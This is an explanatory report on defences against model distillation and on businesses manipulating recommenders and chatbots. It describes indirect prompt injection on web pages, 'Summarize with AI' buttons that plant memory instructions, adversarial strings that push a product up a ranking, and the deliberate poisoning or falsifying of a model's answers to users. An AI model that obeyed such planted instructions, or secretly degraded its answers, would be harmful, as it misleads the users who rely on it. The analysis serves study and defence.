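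The second condition applies only to final answers, so a teacher can meet it with unreadable reasoning that ends in the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking" and gives examples in which the reasoning contains meaningless fragments or switches between languages. Ma and colleagues therefore also require that the altered reasoning keep its meaning.

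### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. Several tokens often fit equally well. Savani and colleagues' method shifts the draw towards tokens that would harm a student model.

The company doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, a small model that Savani and colleagues call the proxy. The method then works as follows:

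1. The company tests the proxy on tasks it wants to protect, such as maths problems. From the results it calculates $g$, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters $\theta$ would increase its error fastest.
2. It saves a second version of the proxy with parameters $\theta+\epsilon g$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number. This version is slightly worse at maths.
3. Before the teacher writes a token, both versions read the text so far and give each possible next token $x$ a probability. The company computes how much more likely the worse version finds it:

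$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x;\theta+\epsilon g)-\log p(x;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

4. The teacher draws its next token from adjusted probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\propto p_{\text{teacher}}(x)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, an ordinary setting for how random a model's choices are, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. At $\lambda=0$ the teacher generates text normally.

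If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, training on $x$ would move the proxy's parameters towards the worse version. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so Savani and colleagues use a symmetry to avoid training the proxy on each one and testing it again. For small changes, training on a token changes the proxy's error by the same amount as worsening the proxy changes the token's log-probability, because both effects are the same product of two gradients. Two passes over the text are therefore enough to score the whole vocabulary.

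An invented example with three tokens and $\tau=1$ shows what $\lambda$ does:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | $\Delta$ | New probability at $\lambda=0.5$ | New probability at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual word | 60% | 0 | 34% | 9% |
| Sensible alternative | 39.9% | 2 | 62% | 45% |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 8 | 3% | 46% |

At the lower strength, the teacher mostly switches to another sensible word. At the higher strength, it writes nonsense almost half the time, because the adjustment grows exponentially with $\lambda$. Even 3% is a lot in a trace of several hundred tokens.

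Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a proxy and a student with about 3 billion each. The method harmed the student even though its calculations hadn't used that model, and the proxy came from a different company's model family. At a strength that left the teacher with 70% accuracy, distillation made the student worse than it had been before. Raising the temperature, which makes all the teacher's choices more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

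However, 70% is a poor result for this teacher, which scored 89% without a defence in a later test on grade-school maths problems. The sample answers would also annoy customers. With the teacher at 82% accuracy, one trace reads normally until its last lines, where the model starts calling a woman named Betty "Stingy Betty". At 71%, the model responds to a question about a painter's sales by repeating "fiber" and writing that it can't help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly.

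### Rewriting the trace afterwards

Ma and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and have a second language model rewrite each finished trace. In the simplest version, the second model gets an instruction to make the reasoning less useful for training. In a better version, another language model proposes many instructions. The company tries each one on a set of traces, trains proxy students on the results and measures how much accuracy they lose. The model that proposed the instructions uses these scores to propose new ones, and the process repeats.

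With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The method reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on normal traces. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

That improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a leading company. The teacher in the experiment had 7 billion parameters and the rewriting model 120 billion. A company that sells the best model available has no better one to correct it, and rewriting every answer with a model of similar size would be expensive.

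Ma and colleagues also tested ways copiers might try to repair the traces. Paraphrasing the traces with another program made the students even worse, and so did a training method that gives more weight to informative steps. More capable students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning better. All these students learned only by imitating traces, and Ma and colleagues say other forms of distillation need further tests.

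A gentler form of rewriting removes a model's remarks to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this works against students with up to 32 billion parameters and doesn't affect the teacher's accuracy. Ma and colleagues agree that it preserves meaning better than other methods but think its effect on students is limited.

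### Deleting the sentences that matter

A copier who notices damaged traces can throw them away or ask for new ones. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found that about 59% of the text in traces from antidistillation sampling had no meaningful content, so a simple filter can catch it. They looked for a change that does more harm relative to how noticeable it is.

Their method deletes "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. Many are remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake", which add no facts but change how the reasoning continues. To find the anchors, it measures which earlier sentences the teacher's network attends to most when processing later ones. It then deletes up to a set number of sentences, starting with plans, self-checks and expressions of doubt, but keeps the problem statement and the final answer.

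Deletion happens after the teacher has finished, so it can't change the teacher's accuracy, which stayed at 54.7% on MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K at every setting. Antidistillation sampling lowered the same teacher's accuracy to between 53.8% and 40.2% on MATH, and to between 38.6% and 11.4% on GSM8K. Students that learned from the shortened traces did worse on both tests in most cases. One exception was a small student on MATH, which was so weak from the start that neither method hurt it much. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, deletion had no effect on students.

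The traces get worse even though accuracy doesn't change. Hartman and colleagues had another language model rate their quality from 1 to 5. Deleting five sentences lowered the average on GSM8K only from 4.89 to 4.68. Deleting 15 lowered it to 1.73, and deleting 30 lowered it to 1.06, which is below the worst score for antidistillation sampling. Solutions to easy problems are short, so deleting that many sentences leaves almost nothing.

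A copier who filters by perplexity would also find traces shortened by deletion more easily than those from antidistillation sampling. At the strongest setting on MATH, the shortened traces had 2.75 times the normal perplexity, while those from antidistillation sampling stayed within 7% of normal. The copier didn't benefit from asking four times and keeping the longest answer in the hope of getting a complete trace.

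### Giving wrong answers on purpose

A company could also answer some questions incorrectly. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student from the same model family. Jiang had the teacher work through a random share of 10,000 training questions but arrive at wrong results. Jiang also tested paraphrased answers and answers without reasoning.

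| Defence | Student: maths | Student: coding | Student: conversation (1–10) | Relative loss in teacher's maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 12.8% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| No reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% |

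Wrong answers hurt customers far more than the copier. With wrong answers at 30%, the teacher lost almost a quarter of its maths score, while the student lost 1.2 points and did slightly better at coding. The student got steadily worse only at conversation. This fits the older finding that random labelling errors do much less harm than errors an attacker concentrates on one kind of input. The wrong answers were scattered over many problems, and the student could still learn sound methods from the correct ones.

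The student in this test also trained on everything it received. A real copier could run the code or check the maths and discard the failures, which would make wrong answers even less effective.

Withholding the reasoning stopped the student from learning maths, but it reduced the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang concludes that none of the nine defences he tested protected the teacher well without making it much less useful to users. The study covers only one pair of related models, and a student from another family might have been easier to disrupt. It didn't test antidistillation sampling or rewriting designed to mislead students, so its negative result doesn't directly apply to those methods.

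### Making extra accounts worthless

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to hinder copiers without making any answer worse. The method relies on the fact that a copier needs many accounts, while most customers have one.

A model's answer depends on the question and on random numbers. Normally each request gets fresh random numbers, so a copier who asks the same question from 100 accounts gets 100 different answers. Under this scheme, the random numbers depend on the meaning of the question and on how often the account has already asked something similar. Every account that asks a question for the first time gets the same random numbers, and so the same answer. A customer who asks again gets different numbers and still sees the usual variety.

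Diao and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which all requests are alike. Suppose a copier has $K$ accounts and sends $T$ requests from each. The possible gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data then shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}\ \text{ normally, and }\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\ \text{ under the scheme}$$

With 100 accounts and 1,000 requests from each, the copier normally gets 100,000 independent examples. Under the scheme it gets 1,000 examples, each repeated 100 times, and the limit on the gap is ten times as high. To get more independent examples, the copier has to send more requests from each account, which makes the accounts easier to spot.

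Real copiers ask many different questions, so the protection depends on how varied the questions for a task are. A copier who spreads different questions across accounts would presumably still collect a lot of useful data. In experiments with a 397-billion-parameter teacher, students with 7 to 8 billion parameters did worse in maths and programming under the scheme.

This method leaves each answer as good as before and only makes the copier's collection more repetitive, so it isn't poisoning in the usual sense. It can still inconvenience some honest people. Two colleagues who ask the model the same question from separate accounts, hoping for independent opinions, would get the same answer and might take the agreement as confirmation.

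### When the copier keeps training

All of these tests depend on what the copier does with the data. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that researchers have tested defences against copiers who don't adapt, under assumptions that differ from one defence to the next. In other areas of adversarial machine learning, stronger attackers later broke many defences that had passed such tests.

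Earlier studies had measured student models straight after distillation. Most serious copiers would then continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues examined this further step in September 2026.

The tests of antidistillation sampling used two student models, one from the Qwen family with 0.5 billion parameters and one from the Llama family with 3 billion. The teacher lost 10% of its performance at low strength, 30% at mild strength and 86% at high strength. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

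| Traces used for distillation | Qwen student, before RL | Qwen student, after RL | Llama student, before RL | Llama student, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no distillation) | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Normal | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High poisoning | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

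For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning removed the effect of low and mild poisoning. Mild poisoning had lowered the student's score by more than seven points, but the student still finished slightly ahead of one that learned from normal traces. Only high poisoning did lasting damage, but it also reduced the teacher's performance by 86%, and no company could sell a teacher that weak.

However, the Qwen student gained little from distillation. It reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, and distillation from normal traces added only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove. The result is clearer on Minerva, one of the two harder tests, where the student scored 36.9% without distillation, 39.4% with normal traces and 39.2% with mildly poisoned ones, so it kept nearly all the benefit of copying.

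The Llama results were the opposite. Normal traces added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, but students that learned from poisoned traces finished two to three points below one that hadn't copied at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may just have had a worse teacher. Even so, the defence worked in this case, because the copier would have done better without the data, but it also made the teacher at least 10% worse for everyone.

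Reinforcement learning can repair a student because it needs only occasional successes. A student that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually fail it in a test, but if it makes hundreds of attempts during training, reinforcement learning can reinforce what it did in the few correct ones. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation is especially good at giving a student these rare successes, and reinforcement learning at making them reliable. Poisoned traces may still contain enough sound steps to give a student the rare successes.

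The researchers also tested the protection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use, showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. They found that a copier can produce useful training material from the summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on this material did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. The researchers told the three companies before publishing.

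They conclude that any defence is likely to fail if customers can still follow the reasoning, because a copier can follow it too. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their experiments, which covered only maths and student models with at most 3 billion parameters. They didn't test rewritten traces, deleted sentences or shared random numbers. But their argument is a problem for any company that promises both useful explanations and protection from copying.

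### Self-defence or unfair competition?

Companies that poison their outputs can argue that they are protecting their own work. Developing a leading model is expensive, and a copier can get similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic says the three Chinese companies also broke its terms of service and used false accounts. A copier can avoid the poison by not copying, unlike the victims of a poisoned public dataset, who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also argues that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. It has a commercial interest in that argument, since measures against copying would also hold back its competitors.

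Critics of such poisoning can point out that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate" when companies apply it to their own models, and OpenAI has offered it to customers as a service. In its report on Anthropic's accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Researchers have also trained well-known models, including Stanford's Alpaca, on the outputs of commercial models. If the largest companies can secretly spoil such data, universities and small firms may find it harder to build alternatives.

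Secrecy matters to the dispute because a copier who is openly refused service can go elsewhere, while one who is secretly given poisoned answers keeps paying for them. The copier's customers may suffer too. Ma and colleagues describe the purpose of anti-distillation as making the student, the copied model, unreliable, but people who use that model won't know why it makes mistakes, or even that it is a copy.

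Paying users of the original model would be harmed most directly. If 15% of answers were deliberately wrong, they would lose about an eighth of the model's maths performance and would not know which answers to distrust. Unlike visitors to a website, they have a contract with the company, so they might have a legal claim. Researchers who study how models reason would draw false conclusions from altered traces. Someone learning maths from a trace would miss the planning and checking that Hartman and colleagues delete first, which are useful habits for a beginner to see. Developers who distil a model with the company's permission would need a way to get clean answers.

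A company could limit the harm by poisoning only the answers it gives to suspicious accounts, and researchers have designed several systems that alter answers once an account's questions look unusual. These systems need very few false positives. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to copiers. If its detector caught 90% of the copiers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, the company would give poisoned answers to 21,600 copiers' accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. To keep the number of honest accounts affected below 1,000, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Honest customers would also find it hard to appeal, because the company wouldn't tell them it had started giving them bad answers.

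Open refusal is fairer to such customers, since they at least know that something is wrong. Javaheri and colleagues mention that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 declines cybersecurity questions, and that this reportedly stopped one company from copying its skills in that field. But the refusals also leave security professionals without answers to legitimate questions.

A company can also mark its answers to recognise copies later. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret pairing of a trigger and a response into 10% of the traces. A student trained on them gives the response when the trigger appears, so the mark is effectively a harmless backdoor. With 20 test questions, they detected 99% to 100% of marked students and wrongly flagged at most 2% of unmarked ones. The teacher remained as accurate as before. But a mark only proves that copying took place, and a company may have trouble enforcing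 its terms if the copier is in another country. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill against the extraction of capabilities from American models. Hartman and colleagues cite the bill as a sign that copying has become a matter of national policy.

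## How do businesses manipulate shared AI models to beat their competitors?

A business can take sales from its competitors by changing what shared AI models recommend. Most businesses have no competitor whose own model is worth sabotaging. A kettle maker's rivals, for example, don't train models, but they depend on models that other companies run, such as an online shop's recommender system and fraud detector, and the chatbots that customers ask for advice. The targets are the rivals, not the company that runs the model, and the model may still work normally for every other product.

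An attack can harm a rival without mentioning it, because a recommendation has a limited number of places. If a chatbot names three kettles and a fourth maker gets its product onto the list, one of the original three drops off.

### Push and nuke attacks

Researchers have studied this kind of manipulation since the early 2000s, mainly in recommender systems that learn from customers' ratings. Attackers use fake accounts to promote their own product, called a push attack, or to demote a competitor's, called a nuke attack.

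One common type of system predicts how a customer would rate a product by averaging the ratings of the people whose tastes are most similar to the customer's. Suppose a shop uses the 20 most similar people, called neighbours, and an attacker replaces five of a customer's neighbours with fake accounts. The fake accounts give the rival's kettle one star and the attacker's kettle five.

| | Average of 20 real neighbours | Average after 5 fakes replace real ones |
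|---|---|---|
| Rival's kettle | 4.5 | 3.63 |
| Attacker's kettle | 3.5 | 3.88 |

The rival's kettle was a full star ahead, and now the shop recommends the attacker's. The same five accounts carried out both attacks.

To become neighbours, the fake accounts need plausible tastes, so the attacker also has them rate other products, called filler items. If they give each filler item roughly its average rating, they resemble many ordinary customers. In *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007) also studied a cruder version, the love/hate attack, in which each fake account gives randomly chosen filler items the highest rating and the target the lowest. The love/hate attack requires almost no knowledge of the system, yet it was one of the most effective nuke attacks on recommenders that compare users.

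Attackers who calculate their fake ratings can do more with fewer accounts. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) calculated fake ratings to attack recommenders that link customers and products in a network. With fake users making up 1% of the total, they got a target product recommended to 580 times more real users in some scenarios. The product must have been recommended to less than 0.2% of real users before the attack, since 580 times a larger share would exceed 100%.

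That was a simulation on stored ratings, but similar attacks have worked on live websites. Many sites recommend items that people often view together. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) changed recommendations on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn by having a program repeatedly visit chosen pairs of pages, without buying anything or writing reviews.

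### Framing a rival for fraud

Online shops look for fake reviews and punish sellers who buy them. A seller can exploit this by buying suspicious reviews for a competitor.

*Prime and Punishment*, a 2018 article by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, describes such a case. Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon, found that one of his scopes had received 16 five-star reviews overnight, when it normally got about one a day. Many of the new reviews described a different scope. Plansky reported them to Amazon, which removed most of them. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, took down his listings and froze the money in his account. According to Dzieza, a rival had framed him, and it took Plansky weeks to get the shop back.

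In a similar attack in April 2014, Dong Zhichao, who sold plagiarism checks for academic papers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, hired Xie Wenhao to place about 1,500 orders with a competing shop. Taobao concluded that the shop was faking its own sales and lowered it in the search results. Courts in Nanjing convicted both men of sabotaging a business. Orders leave records of accounts and payments, which probably made the two men easier to find than whoever anonymously sent doctored files to antivirus companies.

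The attackers didn't have to change the fraud detector in either case. Taobao and Amazon were right that the orders and reviews were fake, and wrong only about who had arranged them. Marketplaces can't easily fix this by changing the penalty. Suspending every seller who receives fake reviews makes it more profitable to frame a rival, while merely deleting the reviews lets sellers buy praise for themselves and risk little more than what they paid for it.

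### An invented wristband

Many chatbots fetch web pages and base their answers about products on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A seller can influence these answers just by publishing pages that the search will find, which is much easier than getting text into training data and keeping it effective there. Publishing content designed to change what AI assistants say about a product or subject is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), named after the older practice of optimising pages for search engines.

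GEO became widely known in China on 15 March 2026, when the state broadcaster showed its annual programme on consumer fraud. For the programme, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9. Its features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and a "black hole-level" battery, according to the research group China Media Project. The insider used Liqing GEO, software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to produce reviews by customers and experts who didn't exist.

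More than a dozen articles were enough to get two widely used AI models to recommend Apollo-9 to people asking about wearable devices, according to Cheng (2026) in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*. The models did so within hours of the articles' publication. China Media Project gives a slightly slower timeline, in which one chatbot recommended it within hours and several did after three days. Neither account gives the number of chatbots or questions the reporters tried, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

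ByteDance told reporters that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said that the core reasoning of its model Qwen was unaffected. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out manipulated answers, because a model that reasons normally from false pages can still recommend a product that doesn't exist.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, who had done something similar a few weeks earlier with a single page. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers suggested it might be a joke. After Germain added that the article was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

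Nobody else had published a ranking of journalists who eat hot dogs, so Germain's page had no competition. The market for wristbands is crowded, which makes the Apollo-9 result more worrying for real manufacturers. The 北京青年报 report *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a case with real competitors. A little-known liquor brand published articles on small websites claiming that it had scored higher than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous liquors. Several AI platforms then included it in their top ten, presumably displacing another brand.

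### What the service costs

A GEO provider first chooses which chatbots should mention the client, and in answer to which questions. It then writes articles that match those questions and places them on news sites that accept payment or, more cheaply, on personal accounts at large web portals. It asks the chatbots the questions before and after the articles are published. According to 北京青年报, the provider considers the job done if the brand appears only in the later answers. Many clients are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on the big platforms, or makers of health devices and cosmetics, which have high profit margins.

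China Media Project reports that three months of such a service cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform. It couldn't keep that promise to every client if, for example, four wristband makers each bought the guarantee.

Listed companies pay more, about 50,000 yuan a quarter or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, according to Caixin Global. They meet GEO providers before publishing their earnings to shape what chatbots tell investors. The providers promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the client's version. They use the same methods to bury bad news about a client and to carry out nuke attacks, planting damaging information about its competitors. These claims come largely from people who sell the service and benefit if it sounds powerful.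 Caixin's summary names no company that was attacked in this way.

Caixin also cites a forecast that the GEO market will grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion by 2031. Steady growth at that rate would imply about $1.8 billion in 2026. GEO also covers honest work, such as making product pages easier for a chatbot to read, so the forecast doesn't measure the trade in fake reviews.

The industry's own figures deserve particular caution. In June 2026, a Beijing regulator punished the GEO firm Baifu, which had claimed 49% of the market. 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) reports that investigators could find only 27 companies that had used its GEO services. Baifu had adapted the number from other firms' advertising and spread it through paid articles to improve its position in chatbots' answers. Its contracts promised clients a top-three or top-five place, and it wrote their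 articles with AI tools without checking whether they were true.

### Experiments on product rankings

In controlled experiments, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), whose paper introduced the term GEO, tested nine ways of rewriting a web page to make it more visible in a chatbot's answers. They measured visibility by how much of the answer was based on the page, giving more weight to the beginning of the answer. Adding quotations, statistics and references to sources worked best, raising visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old way to rank higher in search engines, had little effect.

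They also rewrote all the pages on a subject at once to see what would happen if everyone adopted the method. When every page added references, the page that ranked fifth in the ordinary search results gained 115% in visibility on average, while the top page lost 30%. Lower-ranked pages can therefore reduce a stronger competitor's visibility without mentioning it. However, the experiment used GPT-3.5 and covered questions of all kinds, so the figures may not apply to current assistants' answers about products.

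Other researchers optimised text for the model rather than for human readers. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave a language model descriptions of invented coffee machines and a user's request for an affordable one. The model normally left out one machine, which cost $199. They used the model's parameters to calculate a string of characters that would make it name this machine first, and added the string to the product description. The machine went to the top of the list at the same price. Sellers usually can't see a commercial chatbot's parameters, so this experiment is close to the best case for an attacker.

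Sellers may not need that access. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) used one language model to write and improve text meant to influence another. The texts reliably promoted products that had ranked low, and they also worked on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) shows that attackers could promote their own product and discredit competing ones by putting instructions on web pages about which product the model should prefer. This form of indirect prompt injection worked on Microsoft's Bing and on Perplexity.

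Nestaas and colleagues also showed that sellers end up in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone has a reason to do something that leaves them all worse off. Suppose two sellers share 1,000 customers who buy what a chatbot recommends:

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A sells 500, B sells 500 | A sells 200, B sells 800 |
| A manipulates | A sells 800, B sells 200 | A sells 450, B sells 450 |

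Whatever B does, A sells more by manipulating, and the same is true of B. If both do it, the answers get worse, 100 customers stop using the chatbot, and each seller ends up with 450 sales instead of 500. Similarly, the head of a GEO firm told the Chinese broadcaster that his clients "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning" while doing it themselves.

### Instructions behind a summary button

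GEO affects answers to anyone whose question leads to the planted pages. A seller can also try to influence one user's assistant for a long time through its memory, a list of facts and preferences that many assistants now store and use in later conversations.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to insert instructions favouring themselves into the memories of people's AI assistants. A button on a website, labelled something like "Summarize with AI", links to the visitor's own assistant and opens it with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The assistant may treat this as the user's wish because it arrives as a message from the user. Weeks later, the user might ask which supplier to choose and get a biased answer without connecting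 it to the button.

Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests contained whole advertising texts. Free software and website plugins create the buttons automatically, so a company needs no technical skill to use them.

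These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many users clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction or how much its later recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. It still suggests the technique is "already widespread", but this is hard to judge from 31 companies without knowing how many links the researchers examined.

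All the requests Microsoft quotes praise the sender, and none attacks a competitor by name. Under the heading of competitor sabotage, Microsoft describes a freelancer whose assistant keeps recommending the same invoicing service and who never considers equally good alternatives. In recommender systems, this is called a push attack, and the other services lose customers only because the assistant doesn't mention them.

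### What exactly has been poisoned?

The press calls nearly all of these practices poisoning. The World Internet Conference (2026) notes that Chinese media use the word for GEO as a whole, and China Media Project describes how officials have extended it to ideological threats. Schneier's title refers to training data, but a page that appears in answers within a day has almost certainly reached them through web search, because retraining a model normally takes far longer. Caixin's summary cites the 250-document study as evidence that GEO is dangerous, but that study planted a backdoor during training and did not examine how a chatbot uses pages it retrieves.

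Lian Yunbo, an AI expert at a Chinese state research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that the first question is whether the problem arose during training or while the model was gathering material for an answer. This determines who is affected, how long the effect lasts and how to remove it.

| What the attacker changes | Who gets biased answers | How long the effect lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
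| Ratings in a recommender system | Customers of that platform | Until the platform discards the fake ratings | Deleting the fake accounts and recalculating |
| Web pages that a chatbot retrieves | Anyone whose question leads to them | As long as the search finds the pages or copies of them | Deleting the pages, or ranking them lower |
| An assistant's stored memory | One user | Until someone deletes the entry | Deleting it in the assistant's settings |
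| A language model's training data | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Until the developer replaces the model, unless later training weakens the effect | Retraining without the text, or training against the effect |

Only the attacks in the first and last rows are poisoning in the strict sense. Planted pages and memories don't change the trained model, so the AI company can often repair the damage in hours without retraining. A user can delete a false memory in seconds, but only if they think to look for it.

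Deleting a planted article may not end its influence on a chatbot. 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition lawyers at Nankai University, point out in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that other websites may have copied the article before its author deleted it, and that platforms may keep stored versions. A single test can't show that the effect has gone, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If it still recommends a fake product in 30% of its answers, one test will miss the problem 70% of the time, while ten independent tests will all miss it only about 3% of the time. 陈 and 朱 therefore recommend repeated tests on different days.

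The same variation makes it hard for a victim to collect evidence. Lian told 北京青年报 that an answer biased today may be normal again tomorrow.

Planted pages can also become poisoned training data if a developer's crawler collects them for a future model. Deleting the pages after that would not undo the poisoning, although ordinary fine-tuning may remove most of the effect, as it did in Graf and colleagues' tests. For an advertiser, influencing a chatbot's web search is faster and probably more reliable than poisoning its training data, at least as long as the chatbot searches the web.

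### How regulators have responded

China had no specific rules on GEO when the wristband was on television, Cheng reports, but lawyers thought it could begin punishing the worst cases without them. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from GALA, an international network of advertising lawyers, lists existing laws against false advertising, unfair competition and misleading consumers that already cover much of the practice. The lawyers also expected action because the same programme had exposed abuses in targeted advertising a decade earlier, and several years of enforcement campaigns had followed.

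In April 2026, China's internet regulator began a campaign against abuses of AI, including data poisoning. By July, authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed nine open datasets, according to 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). These totals also cover unregistered models, missing labels on AI-generated content and other violations, so they don't show how much GEO the campaign stopped.

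The two known fines for GEO firms are small. Baifu had to pay 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that a regulator in Shenzhen fined another provider the same amount in October 2026. That firm had used software to find out which kinds of content chatbots tended to cite, then published invented industry scores on several social platforms. If Caixin's prices are right, a provider can earn 50,000 yuan in three months from a single listed company, so a fine of this size will hardly deter one with many clients. The bad publicity may hurt it more. Baifu apologised publicly and insisted that no customer had suffered.

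Regulators probably chose false advertising as the charge because it is easier to prove than interference with an AI system. 陈 and 朱 explain that showing the firm published invented rankings or scores can be enough to prove false advertising. The authorities don't have to prove that a chatbot cited them or that anyone was deceived. To punish a firm for disrupting a chatbot's operation, they would need evidence of the technical interference and its effects.

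China also has voluntary standards for the GEO industry. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) says they cover contracts, pricing, manipulation and how providers measure visibility in AI answers. Honest providers may welcome these standards, but a firm that makes up its market share figures seems unlikely to follow them.

AI companies have a reason to act, because customers may leave a chatbot that repeats advertising as advice. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek opened its search technology to other developers and said it would filter out GEO manipulation. 寻空 (2026) cautions in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that the filter may not recognise every manipulation. 寻空 expects the dishonest part of the trade to shrink as models get better at checking information, because its profits depend on models failing to check.

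In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews, including ones written by AI, since October 2024. It also bans companies from presenting review websites they control as independent, which would cover some invented rankings. Each violation can cost more than $50,000. The rule applies to what a company publishes, whether people read a fake review themselves or a chatbot repeats it.

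### Where marketing ends and attack begins

A company that publishes accurate product information in a form that chatbots can easily use is doing ordinary marketing, even if competitors lose customers. 陈 and 朱 consider this normal competition and add that publishing something many times doesn't make it illegal.

Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now advises companies on legal publicity, proposed in 北京青年报 that content is "poison" if it contains untrue information. By this test, false praise, such as the claims about Apollo-9 and Baifu's market share, is as much poison as an invented defect in a competitor's product. One advantage is that a court can apply the test without understanding how a language model works.

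陈 and 朱 think that true statements can also mislead. A firm might publish hundreds of articles about its wristband's excellent battery and never mention that the device measures blood sugar badly. A chatbot that finds only these articles may call the wristband the best choice. But all advertising is selective, and 陈 and 朱 don't offer a precise limit. They would judge a campaign by whether it misleads people as a whole and whether readers can recognise it as advertising.

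The summary buttons are a problem for Fu's test because "remember this company" is an instruction, which can't be false. The deception is in the button's label, which offers the visitor a summary but doesn't mention that the button also gives the assistant a lasting instruction. If the label mentioned both, most people would probably call it pushy advertising. The string of characters in the coffee machine experiment also contained no lie about the product. It exploited a weakness in the model and would give a human buyer no reason to choose the machine. In both cases, the seller relies on the customer not seeing how the recommendation came about.

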